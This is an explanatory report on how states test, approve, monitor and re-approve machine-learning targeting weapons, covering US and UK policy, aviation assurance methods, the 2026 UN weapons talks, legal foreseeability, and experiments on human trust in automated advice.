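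Richard and colleagues report that methods for monitoring input data are more mature than those for monitoring the behaviour of agents, and that organisations apply monitoring methods inconsistently. They cite a monitor with adjustable alarm thresholds that detected sudden changes faster than one with fixed thresholds. But if the thresholds adjust to the system's recent behaviour, they can shift along with a slow decline, so that no alarm goes off. For agentic systems, they suggest keeping an unchanged copy of the approved version and running a sample of live inputs through both the copy and the system in use. A frozen recognition model would always give the same outputs as its copy, so developers would need newly labelled images from the field to detect a slow decline in its performance.

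## How are learning weapons approved, and what happens when they change?

Armed forces approve a learning weapon much as they approve any other. Lawyers check that it is lawful, testers measure how well it works, and senior officials sign the approval. They all assume that the weapon will stay the same once it is in service. But a team can retrain a target recognition model overnight without changing the rest of the weapon, and the main rules set no measurable limit on how much the weapon's behaviour can change before it needs approval again.

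### Why aircraft software rules don't fit learned weights

Civil aviation has a long-established way of approving software that lives depend on. Most airliner software follows DO-178C, a standard from 2011. Engineers break down what the aircraft needs into detailed written requirements, write code to meet each one, and test the code against it. They record these links so that an inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, or any requirement to its code and tests. Engineers must remove or justify any line that serves no requirement.

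For software whose failure could be catastrophic, testers must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rule for the ship's gun has two conditions, so three tests are enough:

| Closing speed (metres per second) | Distance at which the path passes the ship (metres) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 400 | Fires |
| 250 | 400 | Holds fire |
| 350 | 600 | Holds fire |

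Only the speed differs between the top two rows, and only the distance differs between the top and bottom rows.

The code that runs a target recognition model could pass this kind of inspection. It is mostly multiplication and addition, and an inspector can trace it to the requirement that the computer run the network correctly. But the weights determine whether the model classifies a truck as a launcher, and nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. A single image is enough to run nearly every line of the code, so test coverage can be close to 100 per cent even if the model gets most images wrong.

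### What aviation regulators propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants evidence about data and training where developers can't trace the model's weights. It calls this learning assurance and described it in a March 2024 concept paper. Developers define the conditions in which the model will work, show that their data cover those conditions, keep the test data separate, and record how they trained the model. They test the trained model, then test it again once it is installed on the aircraft's computer. The second test could catch a mismatch such as the swapped colours described earlier.

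An inspector could still trace a requirement such as "recognise the runway in rain" to the rainy images in the training data and to the test results on other rainy images, but not to particular weights. In November 2025 EASA turned these ideas into a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026.

The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap in 2024 that separates models that stay fixed in use ("learned" systems) from those that keep changing ("learning" systems). Developers would have to show that each version of a learned system is safe before it flies. The agency plans to start with learned systems because learning systems would need continual checks.

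Neither agency approves weapons, but armed forces could borrow the method. The hardest part to transfer is the claim that the data cover the conditions of use, because an enemy has every reason to change how its launchers look, a problem that landing aids don't face with runways.

### Legal review of a hypothetical weapon

Suppose a country wants a drone that searches a marked area of desert for missile launchers and attacks any that its learned model finds, without asking an operator. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires member states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result. Britain belongs to the protocol, and although the United States does not, Pentagon policy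 also requires legal reviews.

Reviewers check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects. The drone carries an ordinary explosive charge, so the difficult question is whether users can direct it, which depends on how often the model flags civilian vehicles and in what conditions. Reviewers judge a weapon by its expected use, so the conditions they write into their opinion matter as much as the verdict. For example, an approval for use in the desert by day would not cover use over farmland at dusk.

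The lawyers rely on the testers for their facts. If they trusted the near-perfect test score in the sensor B example, they would approve a weapon that attacks every civilian truck it detects. They might notice the problem if they asked who labelled the test images and requested results by sensor and terrain.

Methods for these legal reviews are still developing. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises the third expert meeting that the Australian government has convened on the subject. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has published a notice from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that places both legal reviews and assurance work in the purchasing phase. Buyers also have the most power in that phase to demand the training data and a saved copy of every version, which investigators would need after a wrong strike.

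### What US Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, dates from January 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A commander can meet that requirement by deciding where, when and how to use the weapon, without approving each target.

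Testers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It must complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. Its controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive also calls for technology and data sources that the relevant staff can inspect, audit and explain. The amount of explanation required remains unsettled. One official might accept a record of the training images and test results, while another might expect to know why the model flagged a particular truck, which its developers may be unable to explain.

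The desert drone would need two senior reviews on top of its legal review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, and a recent law requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

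The route changes if a person stands between the model and the attack:

| Version of the system | Testing under the directive | Two senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks launchers that it finds itself | Yes | Yes, unless waived |
| Attacks only a launcher that an operator has selected | Yes | No, unless it also has an autonomous mode |
| Unarmed software that lists launchers for an analyst | No | No |

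All three versions could use the same model and make the same mistakes. The table relies heavily on the operator and the analyst to catch them, but they are likely to miss more if they have only ten seconds per target or tend to trust the screen. A decision-support system such as Maven falls outside the directive because it is not a weapon, even when it helps produce a thousand targets in a day. Some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases are also exempt from the directive's senior reviews, although testers still have to examine them.

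### The British rules

The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of a broader rulebook, JSP 936, in November 2024. It covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to all three versions of the launcher system, including the unarmed software. It puts into practice five principles from 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, reducing bias and harm, and reliability. Each major defence organisation has to name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams have to assess risks throughout a system's life. The separate review under Article 36 applies only to weapons and methods of warfare.

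Britain rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Its policy allows people to provide this involvement by setting the system's limits beforehand or by supervising it live. A drone confined to a small area of desert for one hour might therefore be acceptable. The British and American positions are closer than their wording suggests, since neither requires a person to approve every target.

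### When does a retrained model need fresh approval?

Suppose that, six months after approval, the enemy starts parking its launchers under a new kind of netting and the drones fail to detect half of them. The team retrains the model with 500 new images and wants to load the new weights into 200 drones. The airframe, warhead and code stay the same.

If every new set of weights counts as a new weapon, each update needs a new approval. The differences D'Amour and colleagues found between models trained with different random seeds support this view. But repeating 299 live trials, enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, would take about a month, so a team that updated its model every month would never have an up-to-date approved version. People can also die because of a delay. Corrected Patriot software reached Dhahran a day after a Scud missile killed soldiers there.

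Most existing rules instead depend on whether the change is significant. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews calls for a new review when a modification alters a weapon's function, or when a state modifies a weapon that has already passed. Under Directive 3000.09, testers must examine a system again when its operating state changes, for example through machine learning, to confirm that it still has its safety features and works as intended. But a variant needs new senior reviews only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The netting is a new countermeasure, but officials could disagree about whether the difference is substantial, and the team that wants the update has an incentive to call it small.

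Testing the old and new models on the same stored images would give firmer evidence about whether an update needs fresh approval. Suppose the old model gets 300 of 10,000 images wrong and the new one gets 250 wrong, having corrected 200 of the old errors and made 150 new ones. If 60 of the new errors and none of the corrections are among the 400 pictures of buses, the error rate on buses has risen by 15 percentage points even though the overall rate has fallen. At 20 milliseconds per image, running both models on the full set takes less than seven minutes. A rule could require fresh approval whenever the error rate on any civilian class rises by more than one percentage point. The test would miss changes that affect only scenes absent from the collection, so testers would have to keep adding new images and keep them out of training.

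Another option comes from American medical regulation, where the Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of an AI-based medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan". The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what limits they must stay within. If the agency approves the plan, updates that follow it need no new application. The agency issued final guidance on these plans in December 2024.

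A plan for the drone might allow retraining for new netting if the sensor, target classes and area stay the same and the error rate on buses stays below a set limit. A new camera would require a fresh review. Such a plan seems the most practical option for frozen models retrained at base, because it defines what counts as a small change before anyone is in a hurry. It would work only if people outside the development team ran the tests, and it could not cover a countermeasure that nobody had foreseen.

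Any of these rules would be hard to apply to a drone that changed its own weights in flight. Reviewers would have to approve the learning procedure and every model it might produce, and 200 drones could come back with 200 different models. Developers can avoid the problem by freezing the weights before each mission.

### Speed and oversight at the Pentagon in 2026

American policy in 2026 favours faster adoption. The Pentagon's January AI strategy created a Barrier Removal Board. Kane and Chaudhry say the board can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring, meaning those the department set for itself and Congress did not put into law. Because Directive 3000.09 is department policy, the board could in principle waive the directive's tests, but it could not waive the duty to obey the laws of war.

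The strategy also tells the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, within 30 days of their release. This deadline is aimed at systems such as Claude, not at target recognition models. But a language model that summarises intelligence or ranks targets can also affect a strike, and 30 days would barely be enough for the 299 live trials. Kane and Chaudhry argue that because such models change constantly, testing a system once and then using it indefinitely no longer works.

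National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on 5 June, continued in the same direction. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and made assurance one of its four pillars, but assigned no office or money to that work. On 1 May the department had raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in staff and facilities to evaluate them.

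The Pentagon has guidance on responsible AI. GAO's report of 14 October traces it from five ethical principles in 2020 to six "foundational tenets" in 2021 and 64 lines of work in 2022. The tenets cover areas such as oversight, testing and monitoring, but they come from a memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the memo is "not a department instruction" (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

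GAO surveyed ten officials, each involved in a different AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition, surveillance processing and tools for tactical decisions. NPR reports that most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and gives these results:

| Answer | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the responsible AI tenets | 4 |
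| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after fielding | 3 |

The six officials who had identified risks may have had careful teams, since finding risks is one purpose of testing. The three who did not know about monitoring are more worrying, because nobody can notice that a model is getting worse in the field without checking its results there. However, some projects were still at an early stage, and ten selected projects can't show how common these problems are among the department's 378 reported uses of AI.

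The office that should help such teams had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. GAO found that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. It recommended that the department address the shortage and define roles in the forum where its components discuss responsible AI. The department agreed, but GAO told NPR on 22 October that the department had not yet made the changes. GAO also records that in August 2025 the department moved its chief AI office down a level, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary.

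Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued for moving faster in a January speech quoted by NPR. He called committee cycles of "months and years" unacceptable and described military AI as a race in which the risks "of moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". GAO partly agrees, noting that adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the policy, agree that many of the barriers should have been removed long ago.

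The argument is stronger for some delays than for others. If the old model in the drone example finds 20 of 40 launchers a month and the retrained one would find 36, a month spent waiting for a committee leaves 16 more launchers free to fire. But the comparison on 10,000 stored images takes only seven minutes, so skipping it would save almost no time. Live trials are harder to judge, because they take weeks but can reveal faults that the stored images don't. Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has studied, and work around it.

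### What the UN experts agreed in September 2026

International rules could set a common minimum for these national procedures. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's group of governmental experts adopted by consensus a set of "elements of an instrument", which is non-binding material for a possible agreement.

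In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari examines a draft text that describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, and without intervention by a human operator. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated".

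Sari thinks the new wording may be much broader. In a network, one sensor may detect a truck, a program elsewhere may classify it and any of several weapons may attack it, and these roles can change from hour to hour. States might then have to review sensors and software under Article 36 merely because they could contribute to an autonomous attack. That could cover some of the unarmed software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It would also make changes harder to define, since connecting a new sensor might create a new weapon. Sari considers it unclear whether the experts intended this.

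In March 2026 the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged states to put text on predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability back into the draft. It also cautioned against testing based on "realistic simulations". By July all four words were back, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The July draft also called for testing in realistic and variable operational environments, and prohibited the use of weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require.

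On 3 September the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented another draft. He explained that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text now asked states to ensure that the weapon "can be understood" (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Some delegations objected that terms in the same paragraph had no agreed meaning in the laws of war. He kept the paragraph and added an explanation of what the terms required.

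He presented the adopted report a week later, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". He did not mention explainability, but the speech was short, so the omission doesn't establish whether the word was removed on the final day of talks.

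Users could understand a learned weapon's likely effects from a good test record without knowing why its model selects one truck over another. A strict duty to explain each choice would rule out most current image networks. A heat map might satisfy a looser duty, even if the map would look much the same for an untrained network.

The chair also removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing among other things. He said that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing duties. The ICRC also regretted the loss of a limit in the December 2025 draft, which had restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use. A weapon whose model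 recognised the bus correctly could still attack it after it had returned to civilian use. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft did not contain. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental.

### The November decision

By early September, more than 70 states supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed that states negotiate for 15 days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol, a binding addition to the convention, by 2028 (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

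The November conference adopted a weaker mandate. On 21 November states agreed to start developing rules and gave the experts two years to draft a text, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

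Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law applied in full to weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It wanted each state to decide for itself how people should control such weapons. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block the experts' text.

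## What can a commander foresee, and is that enough?

A commander can know how often a machine-learning weapon makes mistakes, and in what conditions it makes more of them, but can't predict what it will do in a particular attack. The laws of war mainly require the commander to know those conditions and apply that knowledge to the time and place of the attack. Lawyers disagree about whether testing can provide this knowledge, or whether someone must also understand why the weapon's outputs are correct.

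### One road, three kinds of knowledge

Suppose a commander wants to stop missile launchers from using a road that also carries civilian trucks. The commander has loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. They all carry the same frozen model, and each attacks the first vehicle that the model flags as a launcher. As soon as one attacks, the commander sends another. Suppose also that 20 launchers and 1,000 civilian trucks use the road in ten hours of daylight.

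The commander may know only the model's average error rates. In tests, it flagged 90 per cent of launchers and 1 per cent of civilian trucks. At those rates, it would flag about 18 launchers and 10 civilian trucks on this road, so 10 of 28 attacks, or 36 per cent, would hit the wrong vehicle. A commander who took the 1 per cent as the chance of a wrong attack would greatly underestimate the risk.

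Knowing the conditions in which the model errs helps much more. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of ordinary trucks but 5.5 per cent of tankers, and tankers made up a tenth of the trucks in the test. If they make up 60 per cent of the trucks at night, the model will flag 3.5 per cent of all civilian trucks. With the same number of vehicles, 35 of 53 attacks, or 66 per cent, would then hit civilians.

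The commander cannot tell from either set of figures whether the munition launched at 21:40 will dive at the grey tanker now approaching the bridge, because that depends on an image the camera has not yet taken.

Three duties apply to the decision to launch. The duty of distinction requires forces to direct attacks only at military objectives. The munition's average accuracy is not enough to show that an attack meets this duty, because the same munition distinguishes launchers from trucks much less reliably in night traffic. A commander who knew its accuracy in those conditions and launched anyway would struggle to argue that the attacks were aimed at launchers.

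Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. The commander needs an estimate for this road, such as 20 people in ten trucks by day, and must weigh it against the value of destroying 18 launchers. The treaty doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. *Targeting at Machine Speed*, from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, recommends that AI support this judgement and not replace it. But Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that militaries are already bringing AI into decisions about how to weigh expected harm to civilians.

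The duty of precaution requires taking all feasible steps to check targets and minimize civilian harm. A commander who knows about the tankers can attack by day, while one who knows only the average has no reason to prefer one hour to another.

None of these duties requires a commander to foresee what happens to the grey tanker. *Algorithmic fog of war*, a paper on opaque AI in the *Journal of Future Robot Life*, points out that the treaty refers to harm that "may be expected" and advantage that is "anticipated". People who act rationally and in good faith do not break the law just because a reasonable expectation turns out to be wrong. But they must consider the information available to them, including what affects the weapon's accuracy.

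### The argument that an opaque weapon is unlawful

From this starting point, *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that a fully opaque weapon cannot meet the law's requirements. The argument has five premises:

1. Armed forces most want autonomy for complicated, changing places. Hand-written rules work badly there, so developers turn to learned models that people can't easily interpret.
2. Distinction, proportionality and precaution all depend on what people can foresee before an attack.
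3. To foresee enough, a commander needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will behave in the circumstances, including how the surroundings and the enemy's countermeasures could change its performance.
4. Testing an opaque model can't guarantee this, because nobody can list every situation in which it might fail, and real inputs may differ from the training data.
5. After an unlawful attack, the state must find the cause, prevent a repetition and punish those responsible for serious violations. Opacity can make all of this impossible.

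The paper concludes that states could break international law by using fully opaque AI, although no rule explicitly bans it.

The wording of the treaty supports the second premise well, but the fourth is weaker. The commander at the road knows from tests alone that the munition often mistakes tankers for launchers, and this is the kind of knowledge the third premise calls for. The paper accepts that knowing how inputs affect outputs would probably be enough for a commander. It says that expecting anyone to analyse an algorithm when lives are at stake is unrealistic, and that developers should do that work earlier and pass on their findings as conditions of use. It attributes the Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 partly to a failure to look for weaknesses during design, which left operators unaware of them.

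The argument therefore rules out fewer weapons than it first seems to. It clearly applies to a munition that users cannot inspect and that comes with only one accuracy figure, but less clearly to a frozen network that engineers have tested with different trucks, backgrounds and viewing angles. Users of that network cannot see how it works inside, but they know a good deal about when it fails.

The paper also does not settle the required standard. It says that a weapon with more than a remote possibility of unforeseeable behaviour is not adequately controllable and is therefore unlawful. But it accepts that the law does not demand perfect accuracy and that one malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. It asks states to consider what numerical level of reliability would be acceptable.

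### Right answers for the wrong reasons

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences. The desert launcher model, for example, could pass its tests by recognising sand.

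Better tests can help answer part of Boothby's question, since testing with pictures of civilian trucks on sand would reveal the shortcut. But testers would first have to suspect that the sand matters, and they could get that idea from an explanation that pointed to it.

Boothby leaves the question open, but he expects states to require more trust where a mistake would do more harm. He suggests that, on a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. He wants states to set thresholds, a proposal also made in the paper on opaque AI.

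He also argues that commanders may assume the weapons their state issues are lawful, provided they stay within the limits in the accompanying documents. This is reasonable for an officer who has no access to the training data. But the commander then depends on the testers, and Boothby wants them to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong. For a learned model, no one can know that such a list is complete, and the team in the sensor B example would have left its own labelling script off the list.

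The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes a stricter view of unpredictability. In 2021 it called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and suggested using them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. That last condition would rule out using one on the road, however good the model was. The ICRC's wording concerns the weapon's effects, so it doesn't necessarily require an explanation of every calculation inside the network.

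### The case for reliability without explanation

Armies have always used weapons, animals and people whose behaviour they could not fully predict or explain. A gunner cannot say where a particular shell will land, only how widely shells usually scatter. Handlers send dogs to find explosives or seize suspects without knowing what happens in the dogs' brains, and rely on their training and records.

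Soldiers' decisions are hard to explain too, and soldiers may be wrong about why they made them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but none mentioned its position as a reason. Engineers can at least rerun a frozen model on the same image, which nobody can do with a soldier.

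Medicine also accepts treatments based on their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain in 1971. If careful trials show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than the alternatives, it may seem perverse to reject it because nobody can explain its reasoning. Suppose an opaque munition wrongly attacks 1 per cent of the trucks on the road and a readable one wrongly attacks 3 per cent. Choosing the readable one would mean attacking 20 more civilian trucks over ten hours.

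*Algorithmic fog of war* acknowledges that better performance might save more lives and calls for more debate about the trade-off, but it still regards a high-performing system with no interpretability at all as unlawful. The example assumes that the 1 per cent figure would hold in the field. In Shaya's radar experiments, the less restricted network lost its advantage in new scenes.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, argues in *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024) that people overrate explainability. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the issue doesn't arise. Most military systems with AI use fairly simple kinds that are easy to explain. Explanations of opaque systems mainly help designers and the people who fix faults. Users benefit more from training and experience with the weapon. An explanation could even harm them by making them think an explainable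 system is unlikely to be wrong.

Wood does not oppose research on explanations, and his view of what a commander needs is close to that of the paper on opaque AI. Both hold that explanations are mainly useful for designing and repairing systems. According to the paper, however, the law may be breached if even engineers cannot explain a system, while Wood sees this as the loss of a useful tool. *Stop Saying "AI"*, a later article by Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), adds that whether a system's use is permissible usually depends far more on the context and limits of use than on the system itself. It also warns that objections to one kind of military AI may not apply to another.

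### How a learned weapon differs from a shell, a dog or a soldier

The comparison with artillery is limited because gunners know how a shell's errors are distributed. Suppose shells scatter along the line of fire with a standard deviation of 50 metres. A house 200 metres beyond the target is four standard deviations away, and about 1 shell in 30,000 will land at least that far beyond it. If the house is closer, the gunner can calculate the added risk and choose another weapon. Courts can also use this knowledge. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in 2007 that the M-87 Orkan rocket was an indiscriminate weapon as used against Zagreb, because it could not hit specific targets in the city.

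A commander has no similar way to calculate how much a model's error rate will rise between desert and farmland. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, accepts that there is a serious case for military autonomy but stresses that such systems are not reliably predictable outside their training conditions. This reply is strong when conditions are unfamiliar, but it is weak when the model has been well tested in them. If testers have measured the model's performance on hundreds of tankers at night, the commander may know more about its errors than about a newly arrived gunner's.

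Dogs work under tighter limits than the comparison suggests. When a dog seizes the wrong person, only one person is affected. Its handler is also usually close enough to call it back, whereas nobody can call back a munition that is out of radio range.

Soldiers often make mistakes that other people can imagine making. A commander can guess that a tired sentry might mistake a tanker for a launcher at dusk, and can warn the sentry that tankers will pass at nine. Sentries also differ in their faults, whereas every copy of a model has the same ones.

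Boothby considers the main difference between human and AI mistakes to be that others can identify, understand and learn from a person's error, but may be unable to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong in an AI system. This difference is less certain for a frozen model, because engineers can rerun it on edited versions of the image that led to a wrong attack. But a munition destroys its own camera, so they can do this only if it transmitted the image before impact.

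Opacity can also make it harder to punish people. Under the International Criminal Court's rules, a person generally must have known that a result would occur in the ordinary course of events. *Algorithmic fog of war* warns that people who do not know how a weapon works could avoid punishment by saying that they never foresaw the harm. It draws a comparison with the American case against Michael Coscia, a trader whose software placed fake orders to manipulate prices. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for programs with this function. If he had told a learning system only to maximise profit, and it had discovered the trick itself, his intent would have been much harder to prove. Written conditions of use reduce this problem, because a commander who has read that two-thirds of night attacks will hit civilian trucks cannot claim that he did not foresee the harm.

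### Experiments on trust in automated advice

A commander may have a person approve each attack to catch the model's errors. Experiments show that people are much less likely to catch a mistake once a machine has given them an answer. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had 80 students do a simplified flight simulation, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. When it recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it. If people approving attacks on the road accepted wrong flags that often, munitions would still hit six or seven of the ten civilian trucks.

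People can also trust a machine too little. In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with an automated detector's help. The students trusted the detector at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one. Explaining why the detector might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, whether or not it was reliable.

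How much people rely on AI advice changes with their experience of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task with advice from people or AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore leave operators with just enough knowledge to rely on AI too much.

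Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 people who estimated flat prices with help from a model. Those who could see how a simple model calculated its prices were better at predicting its estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and they were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

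Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five studies, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help, and explanations reduced overreliance when they made a hard answer much easier to check. A box around a supposed launch tube might make checking easier in this way, because the operator can look at what is inside the box, but a red glow over the whole truck would not.

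Changing the procedure can also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting advice, for example by asking for their own decision first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least.

None of these experiments tested trained officers in combat, so the percentages may not apply to them. Professionals know their equipment better than students do, but they also have less time and more at stake. The evidence supports Wood's worry that explanations can raise trust without improving judgement, but it also suggests that they can help when a person can quickly check them against the picture.

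### The September hearing and the limits of approval

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the US House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists witnesses from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Oliverio reports that the witnesses doubted that human approval is enough to keep control, and warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it.

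Their warning is expert opinion, not a measurement, but arithmetic shows why speed matters. If 20 officers each work 12 hours and share 1,000 proposed targets, they have a little over 14 minutes for each target. Five officers would have less than four minutes. A rule that requires approval but doesn't specify time, staff or evidence allows either arrangement.

An officer who approves targets one at a time can also miss the total effect of a campaign, such as what a thousand strikes together do to a city, even if every individual judgment is correct. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) covers how decision-support systems increase the speed and scale at which forces can find and attack lawful targets, and how they shape people's responses to recommendations.

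Supporters of autonomy make a similar criticism of last-second approval but draw the opposite conclusion. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) describes an operator who has been awake for 18 hours, is under fire and has seconds to confirm what the software has found. Clicking "approve" may then be only a ritual. The article suggests that the commander has already exercised judgement by setting the area, the type of target, the confidence threshold and the conditions for calling off the attack.

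The American position in the UN talks allows this. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. In the American view, the amount of judgement needed depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. Judgement beforehand can be more careful than a hurried click, but it is only as good as the commander's knowledge of when the model errs. If nobody has told the commander about the tankers, a well-drawn boundary around the road does little to protect their drivers.

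### Limits that work without understanding the model

A commander can reduce harm without knowing how the model works, by restricting where, when and how often it can act. Each limit also lets some launchers escape. For the same ten daylight hours on the road, the invented figures might be:

| Limit | Launchers attacked | Civilian trucks attacked | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | |
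| Area: only a side track that half the launchers and 5 per cent of the trucks use | 9 | 0.5 | Launchers on the main road pass freely |
| Duration: three hours instead of ten | 5.4 | 3 | Later launchers escape |
| Target type: only clear views of a launcher, which the model flags for 60 per cent of launchers and 0.1 per cent of trucks | 12 | 1 | Partly hidden launchers escape |
| Number: five attacks at most | 3.2 | 1.8 | Attacks stop even if all five were correct |
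| Second source: a scout who confirms 80 per cent of flagged launchers and 5 per cent of flagged trucks | 14.4 | 0.5 | Time, and danger to the scout |

Limiting how long a mission lasts and how many munitions are launched reduces the total number of wrong attacks, though their share stays at 36 per cent. These limits matter most when something unexpected happens. If dust makes the model flag every vehicle, five munitions can hit at most five trucks. A shorter mission also leaves less time for the situation to change after launch, for example for a convoy of refugees to turn onto the road.

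The area, target and second-source limits also improve the share, but they depend on other information. The side track helps only if intelligence about its traffic is right. The stricter target rule uses the same model, so it would fail if a shortcut gave tankers very high scores.

A second source helps most when its errors have different causes. The table assumes that the scout's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both judge a long shape under the same tarpaulin, the scout will catch fewer errors. In July 2026 three members of the US House introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, which would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill would rule out checking one model with another that shares its weaknesses. But a non-AI source can also be wrong,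 like the old database that still listed the school in Minab as a military site. A useful rule would also require commanders to check how recent the second source is and where its information came from.

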